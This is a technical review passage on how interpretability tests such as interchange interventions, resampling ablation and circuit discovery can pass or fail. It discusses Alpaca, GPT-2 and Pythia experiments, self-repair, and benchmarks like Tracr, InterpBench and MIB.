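Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two bounds. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms got about halfway from their baseline to Alpaca's accuracy, so they seem partly right if one looks only at the score of 0.72. The lower-bound algorithm also scores well because it is a less detailed version of the algorithm with two checks, so their scores do not conflict.

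The search adjusted 16.8 million numbers in a rotation matrix, and Wu and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each algorithm. They acknowledge that when the search finds no alignment, it could easily have missed one. The high scores are therefore more informative than the low ones. Further tests with changed instructions and inputs supported the result, and IIA was around 85% even on tasks outside the original range.

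### Training a network to have the intended structure

Designers who know what algorithm they want can also train a network to follow it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. The idea is that having a certain causal structure just means responding to interventions in certain ways, so one can train for those responses directly. Unlike DAS, which searches for a variable in a fixed network, interchange intervention training fixes the variable's location and changes the network.

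For the sum of three numbers, the designers would choose a node to hold *a* + *b*. Besides ordinary examples, they would train the network on swaps. With the inputs used earlier, they would run the network on (1, 2, 3) with the chosen node's activation from (4, 5, 6), and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to 12. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers that combine several kinds of data, uses a training loss of this sort:

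loss = KL( network's output distribution after the swap ‖ algorithm's output distribution after the matching swap ).

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree.

The swaps can rule out a shortcut that fits every ordinary training example. In the coin task, suppose both coins are 1 in the base, so *c* is 1, and *a* is 0 in the source. After the node for *a* is swapped, the target is 0, but *c* is still 1. The copying model therefore outputs 1, which is wrong, even though *c* matched the label on every training input. The designers get a new kind of example without collecting new data, but only because they specified in advance that *a* and *b* should determine the answer.

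If a network was trained on certain kinds of swaps, a high IIA on those swaps is weaker evidence than the same score for an ordinary network, because the training optimized for that score. Testing the network on other inputs or other kinds of swaps would be more informative.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

A learned direction can produce the predicted outputs even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that outputs its input. It turns *x* into three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Only *h*₃ carries the answer, because *h*₁ has no effect on the output and *h*₂, which would affect it, is always 0. The table shows swaps from a source of 5 into a base of 1.

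| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden values afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the halfway direction works as well as swapping *h*₃. The direction's *h*₁ part detects the difference between the inputs, and its *h*₂ part changes the output. These parts are unrelated in the original network, but the swap turns a difference in *h*₁ into a change in *h*₂, which Makelov and colleagues call activating a dormant pathway. The resulting hidden values, (3, 2, 1), never occur on ordinary inputs.

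Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden space, have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where a group of heads signals which name position the name movers should avoid. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes this position in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier analysis had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no downstream effect. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights cancel. For the residual stream, they approximated it with the part that does not directly affect the three name movers.

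| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

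A fall of more than 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the goal of the swap. Swapping along the learned MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens that preference. The direction also loses most of its effect when the part that should have no effect is removed. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they do not reject DAS altogether. They consider the residual stream safer because, at a given word position, everything from the earlier layers must pass through it.

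They report a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Given a pair of facts, DAS could find a direction in an MLP activation that, when swapped from one fact to the other, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They think this explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their first objection is that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-value network, part of the *h*₃ direction has no effect on the output, because raising *h*₃ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. When they remove that part, swapping from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, although *h*₃ does carry the answer.

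This number depends on whether we rescale what remains of the direction to length 1. If we do, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5. The output is also 5 for the halfway direction, so the check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction as artificial in such a small network, since rotating the hidden values would exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

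The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 small does the task with over 90% accuracy. They also object that the fall in logit difference can look large when nothing important changes. If there are only two possible names and the probability of the right one goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that three such components together could change the answer.

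Wu and colleagues also object that the test on facts trained and evaluated DAS on the same single pair. A direction that works for one pair might only implement the rule "return the source's answer", from which we would learn nothing interesting about how the model recalls facts. This seems a serious weakness of the GPT-2 XL experiment, but it does not affect the indirect-object experiment, which used new names, places and sentence templates for evaluation.

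When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, they got almost the same scores, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also found that the attention heads of layer 8 add most of the position information, but that no single head in that layer holds enough of it to produce an IIA above 0%. The two groups agree on most of the measurements and disagree mainly about how to interpret a partial effect. Requiring a high IIA would exclude the MLP direction, but not the halfway direction in the three-value network, which succeeds every time. Experimenters can guard against that case by also checking whether the swap produces activations that the network never has on ordinary inputs.

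### Alignment maps that do the computation themselves

DAS uses only rotations and reflections as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes almost meaningless without such a restriction. Their alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The experimenter applies the map, swaps some of the resulting values and then reverses the map.

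The coins show how this can go wrong. Suppose the copying model keeps *a*, *b* and *c* in its hidden layer and then outputs *c*. Define the map

φ(*a*, *b*, *c*) = (*a*, *b*, *c* XOR (*a* AND *b*)),

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The map is reversible, and the third value is 0 on every training input, because *c* equals *a* AND *b*. Now swap *a* for the source's value, *a*′, and reverse the map. The new *c* is 0 XOR (*a*′ AND *b*), which is *a*′ AND *b*, exactly what the intended algorithm predicts. The copying model now has an IIA of 100%, up from 75% with the simple swaps. The model still only copies *c*, and the alignment map computes the AND.

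The theorem extends this to any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
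- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

They therefore tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. They tested a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, IIA for the intended algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two checks are hard to find there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

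They repeated the test on the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

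One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small, because the network's activations do seem to encode the first object. On the indirect-object task, IIA was low when the evaluation used names that were not in the map's training data, a problem that testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful control, because a map that scores 100% on random weights cannot be revealing something the model learned.

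Limiting the map to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may also do some of the computation. If a network stores a variable in a nonlinear form, a linear map may miss it. Researchers who train probes (small models that predict a concept from activations) faced the same tradeoff between accuracy and complexity and never settled it.

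Geiger and colleagues argued against building linearity into the theory, since it might rule out real structure. They would treat each choice of map as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports starting with linear maps because later parts of a network can probably read linearly encoded information easily. It adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses linear maps and limits how much they can magnify an activation.

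*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm does not establish where the network represents each variable. Linear maps do not guarantee the right location either. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that under certain conditions they can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for, and it finds such combinations in experiments. With a more flexible map, the experimenters could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable may still exist elsewhere in a nonlinear form, so the paper recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail and testing them on harder tasks.

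## Can a network pass these tests with the wrong mechanism, or fail them with the right one?

Cancelling errors and overly flexible alignment maps are weaknesses of particular tests, but other problems can affect any test that replaces activations. Some let a shortcut or a false explanation pass, and others make a correct explanation fail.

### Replacements that preserve the shortcut

A replacement can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation that the shortcut uses. In the coin example, the copying model stays at 100% when the new *c* comes from an input with the same label (*a* AND *b*).

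Resampling lowers the copying model's accuracy more when it preserves less of the original input. Suppose the experimenter draws *c* from inputs with the same *a*. When *a* is 0, the label and the borrowed *c* are both 0, so the copying model is right. When *a* is 1, the borrowed *c* depends on another input's *b*, so the model is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 62.5% for fully independent draws.

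Real shortcuts usually fail on some inputs. Suppose *c* matches the label on only 95% of inputs, whatever the label is. The copying model then gives these results.

| Where the new *c* comes from | Accuracy | Outputs that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 95% | 100% |
| An input with the same label | 95% | 90.5% |
| Any input | 61.3% | 60.1% |

With same-label draws, the new *c* is wrong as often as the old one, but on different inputs. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show the model's dependence on *c*, but comparing each output with the original one does. This comparison doesn't help if the shortcut never fails, because same-label draws then change nothing.

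Matched prompts in language-model experiments preserve context in a similar way. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) retested three published circuits to see how much this matters. Two are in GPT-2 small, where one identifies indirect objects and the other completes a date range with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in Python documentation.

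Two tests, each using a million pairs of prompts, resampled every edge outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. In the matched test, the two prompts in a pair shared their context. Indirect-object prompts, for example, had the same place and object and differed only in the names. In the mixed test, any original prompt could be paired with any replacement prompt.

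| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Mixed: mean | Mixed: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

Mixing the prompts made the mean for the indirect-object circuit almost nine times as large, although the published account of that circuit gives no role to the place and object. Something outside the circuit must respond to the context, and the matched test did not disturb it.

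Some of the increase comes from false information in the replacements, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 small uses a shortcut. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit, the replacement came from a single function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. Running both kinds of test at least shows how much a good score depends on shared context.

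### Bad inputs behind a good average

Despite the matched averages, the circuit also fails badly on some inputs. If the full model gives nearly all its probability to one name, a KL divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 0.015%. In one test sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model answers "Stephen", but the circuit gives "Jacob" a much higher probability than "Stephen".

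In the mixed test, the indirect-object circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But four of the ten worst sentences are about a basketball, which doesn't fit this pattern. The later-year circuit has no comparable failures, and its top answer matches the full model's even in its ten worst mixed cases.

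A random sample can miss a rare failure. If a circuit fails on one input in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 random inputs contains no failures with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend reporting the maximum and high percentiles of the divergence, and they work out how many samples an upper bound on a percentile requires. To bound the 99th percentile, an experimenter can draw 1,049 independent pairs and report the sixth-largest divergence. About ten of the pairs should lie above the true 99th percentile. With 95% probability at least six do, which puts the sixth-largest divergence at or above the true percentile.

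Such a bound holds only for the distribution the experimenter samples from, and the indirect-object dataset contains just eight objects. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a stronger guarantee by using neural network verification to find circuits that provably stay faithful over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values.

### Several explanations that pass at once

Even if an explanation passes on every input, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

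They ran each circuit with all other nodes and edges deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. In these 85 circuits, they found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. XOR can be computed through many different intermediate steps. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to search the network for places that might hold the steps of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

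The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

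*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which further interventions identify the right circuit. Nodes *A* and *B* both copy an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is *A* OR *B*. If the experimenter sets either node to 0, the other still gives the right output. *A* alone, *B* alone and the pair therefore all pass as the circuit, and a preference for small circuits leaves *A* and *B* tied. If *X* is 0 and the experimenter instead forces either node to 1, the full network outputs 1. The circuit with only *A* predicts no change when the forced node is *B*, and the circuit with only *B* predicts no change when it is *A*, so only the pair predicts every result correctly.

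Pretrained language models also have many circuits that pass. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Under zero ablation, each picks the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task.

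One of their results makes this less certain. When they deleted the first circuit and kept every other edge, the model picked the right name only 46% of the time, even though the deletion removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either the second circuit needs those 96 edges, or the edges outside both circuits interfere with it. If they interfere, the second circuit works only when they are removed, and the full model may not use it.

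Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could also detect a real difference in mechanism. In a control experiment on small transformers that had learned two rules relying on different components, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

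Variation in where the computation happens is a minor problem for designers who only want to know whether a model computes the right thing. It is more serious if two different algorithms both pass the tests, because one may be the intended mechanism and the other a shortcut.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing each circuit on conditions other than the one it came from. They also found that evaluations should keep only the selected edges, because keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Experimenters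 could therefore report results separately for confident answers.

### Causes that cover for each other

The redundancy that lets several circuits pass can also make a correct claim fail the test. If designers correctly believe that a model relies on one node, but another node computes the same thing, resampling the first node will not confirm their belief.

Mueller separates two versions of this problem with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, Suzy's rock preempts Billy's. Backup name movers are a case of preemption because they take over only when the main name movers fail.

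Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because experimenters can start from one known cause. They can disable it and look for components that have begun to matter.

In a network, overdetermination can arise when a node's activation levels off. Suppose *A*₁ and *A*₂ are each 0 or 1 and feed a node whose value is

*B* = 1 / (1 + e^−(6*A*₁ + 6*A*₂ − 3)).

With both inputs on, *B* is 0.9999. Turning off either one lowers it only to 0.953, but turning off both lowers it to 0.047. An experimenter who tests one node at a time and ignores effects below 0.05 would discard both causes.

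Testing pairs would find them, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, and also suggests testing in both directions, by ablating a node where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the earlier point about AND and OR holds for circuits in general, so an experimenter must both damage clean runs and repair corrupted ones. Either method alone finds every edge into an additive connection, where each input contributes its own share.

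Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to one effect, each usually adds something, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for part of what a component contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they resample the layer's output and let every later layer respond.

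The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers may also need the missing information. In most layers it was smaller. On one prompt, for example, resampling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Later MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 1.0 would seem to add only 0.3.

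Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general explanation, since their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. Part of it comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure *S* of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so normalization magnifies what remains. With *S*′ for the size after ablation,

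change in logit = ( *S* / *S*′ − 1 ) · original logit + ( *S* / *S*′ ) · change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and the head had added 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalization offsets nearly three fifths of the 0.51 loss, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Compensation also varied greatly across tokens, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

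Even the responses of other components may not be repairs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many later components already oppose an earlier one in the undamaged model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations in graded steps, which they call doses. A dose λ of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

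contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1. The component contributes −0.5 in the normal model, 0.5 at dose 0 and 1.5 at dose −1. These values all lie on the same line, though an experimenter who looked only at the first and last might think that a backup had switched on. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Most of this evidence comes from a single task, although seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit also followed the rule.

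Their analysis also explains why single resampled values are hard to compare. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on the matched false one, a resampled value of 3 removes only a quarter of the difference, while a resampled value of 6 strengthens the original signal. If the two activations are 2.5 and 1.5, a resampled value of 0 is a dose of −4, far beyond the false statement's value. Moving the activation in steps from its value on one matched prompt to its value on the other avoids this problem.

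A shortcut can also look unused, and the model can pass, if later layers restore the answer after an experimenter resamples the node that carries the shortcut. To help detect this, the experimenter can measure the effect twice, once with later components free to respond and once with them fixed at their original values. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalization and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most.

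### States the network never reaches

Combining activations from different inputs can put a network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disk of radius 1 centered on zero. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1), both on the disk's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disk. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce points outside almost any natural region, except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured such departures in three common methods, including DAS.

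Many departures from natural activations are harmless. The unusual part of an activation cannot affect the output if the next layer's weights cancel it. Other departures activate units that are inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues constructed a network that outputs class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero and class B otherwise. To change the output from B to A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes' activations in the previous layer.

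| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the answer to A for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works only through unit 3, which the network never uses for class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations, the answer no longer changed to A. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention made the network output a third class once another input rose above 0.75, although in the unaltered network that input never has this effect at such low values.

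Unnatural states are a particular problem when testing for shortcuts, because breaking a perfect correlation always creates combinations that training never contained. Suppose a third model for the coin task computes *a* AND *b*, but also has a unit that forces the answer "error" whenever *c* disagrees with the result. This unit is inactive on every training input. If the experimenter draws *c* independently, *c* disagrees 37.5% of the time, so accuracy falls to 62.5%, the same as for the copying model. The experimenter can still distinguish the two models by their wrong answers, because the copying model follows the new *c* while this one answers "error".

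Software can flag suspicious replacements. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying models that score text, fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations. With μ for its mean and Σ for its covariance matrix, it measures how far a replaced activation *a* is from the mean as

*D* = √( (*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ) ).

By default, *reward-lens* flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged activation as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, but for 768 normally distributed numbers the typical distance is about √768, or 28. Experimenters should instead set the threshold by measuring the distances of ordinary activations that they did not use to fit the distribution.

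Another option is to prevent the departures. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. When they repeated the price-comparison experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty made the swapped activations more natural without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They warn that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and that whether a departure matters depends on what the experimenter is claiming.

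### What to report

A pass is stronger evidence if the replacements broke the correlation that a shortcut would use. A failure is stronger evidence if the replaced activations stayed close to natural ones. One resampling distribution rarely achieves both, so a careful experimenter uses at least two and reports the following for each:

- What the replacement inputs have in common with the originals, such as the label, the sentence template or the topic, and which suspected shortcuts the replacements disrupt.
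- How often individual outputs change, along with the average, a high percentile, the number of independent samples behind it and the worst inputs.
- The effects of damaging clean runs and repairing corrupted ones, for groups of nodes as well as single nodes, and both with and without later components held fixed.
- How many other circuits or algorithms pass the same test, and how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated.
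- How far the replaced activations are from natural ones, compared with the usual distances among natural activations, and whether any units became active only after the replacement.

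## How well do the tests do when the true mechanism is known?

Researchers have no independent record of the correct circuit in a pretrained language model, so they usually judge an explanation by whether the behavior persists under some intervention. To test a method against a known mechanism, they can build a network around a chosen algorithm, or plant a shortcut and check whether the method finds it.

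### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does. The compiler works in six steps:

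1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values each node can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each node into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream and stack the layers.
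6. Write out the weight matrices.

One program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. On the input "xacx", an MLP marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. As described earlier, Miller and colleagues found that three circuit-finding algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly on this network.

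Compiled networks are unusually easy to read, though. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions (superposition). Lindner and colleagues made the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This removed unneeded features and stored the less important ones in superposition, but parts of the network that did nothing before compression still did nothing afterward.

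### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The team started with interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swaps as the intended algorithm would, and found that it was not enough.

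Suppose a network should output 3*x* + 2, and the designers assign this whole computation to one node. The network might compute 3*x* + 2 there but also add *x* at a second node and −*x* at a third. Swapping the first node's value always gives the predicted output, because the other two nodes cancel each other. If *x* is 1 and the experimenter resamples only the second node from an input where *x* is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, although that node should not matter.

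To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues penalized any change in the answer when they resampled a node outside the circuit, in effect using resample ablation as a training objective. They trained until every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no resampling outside it changed the answer on the validation data. In networks trained without the penalty, nodes outside the circuit still affected the output.

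Even when the circuit is known, which nodes have an effect depends on the choice of replacement. When Gupta and colleagues used means instead of resampled values, only nodes in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, some nodes outside it did too. This is because the penalty allows an outside node to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes.

They then ran five discovery methods on 16 of the models and scored each by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to mask (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons against circuits that people had found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates edge effects from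 averaged gradients. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because training to perfect scores had left these models with very small gradients.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a hidden test set. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and grade-school science questions. Another task, about cities, is used only for finding variables. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a model trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit.

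For circuits, the benchmark uses this measure of faithfulness:

*f* = ( *m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit) ) / ( *m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit) ).

Here *m* is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. Since *f* depends on the circuit size the researcher allows, the benchmark averages over sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The average of |1 − *f*| is the circuit-model distance, which is best at 0. The average of *f* is the performance ratio, which is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model.

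The table compares these distances on the indirect-object task with how well each method ranked the edges of the known circuit.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, values from a paired prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
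| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching has the best distance on GPT-2 small but the worst score on the known circuit, where it ranked true edges below false ones more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results are uneven because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

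EAP with mean values ranked the known circuit's edges slightly better than EAP with paired prompts, but its distance on GPT-2 small was about ten times as large. The distance favors paired prompts because the evaluation uses them to replace everything outside the circuit. So a method can look much worse on faithfulness without being worse at finding the true edges. Small differences in the first column mean little, because the comparison includes only one known circuit and random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5.

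The second part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to look for variables. In 17 + 25, for example, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person would carry a one. Setting the carry to zero should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS generally did best. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Their features did no better than single neurons. On the carry, every method scored at chance in Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1, DAS reached 54% accuracy averaged over layers and 65% in its best layer. These models may not use a carry at all, and the benchmark does not show whether the method or the hypothesis failed.

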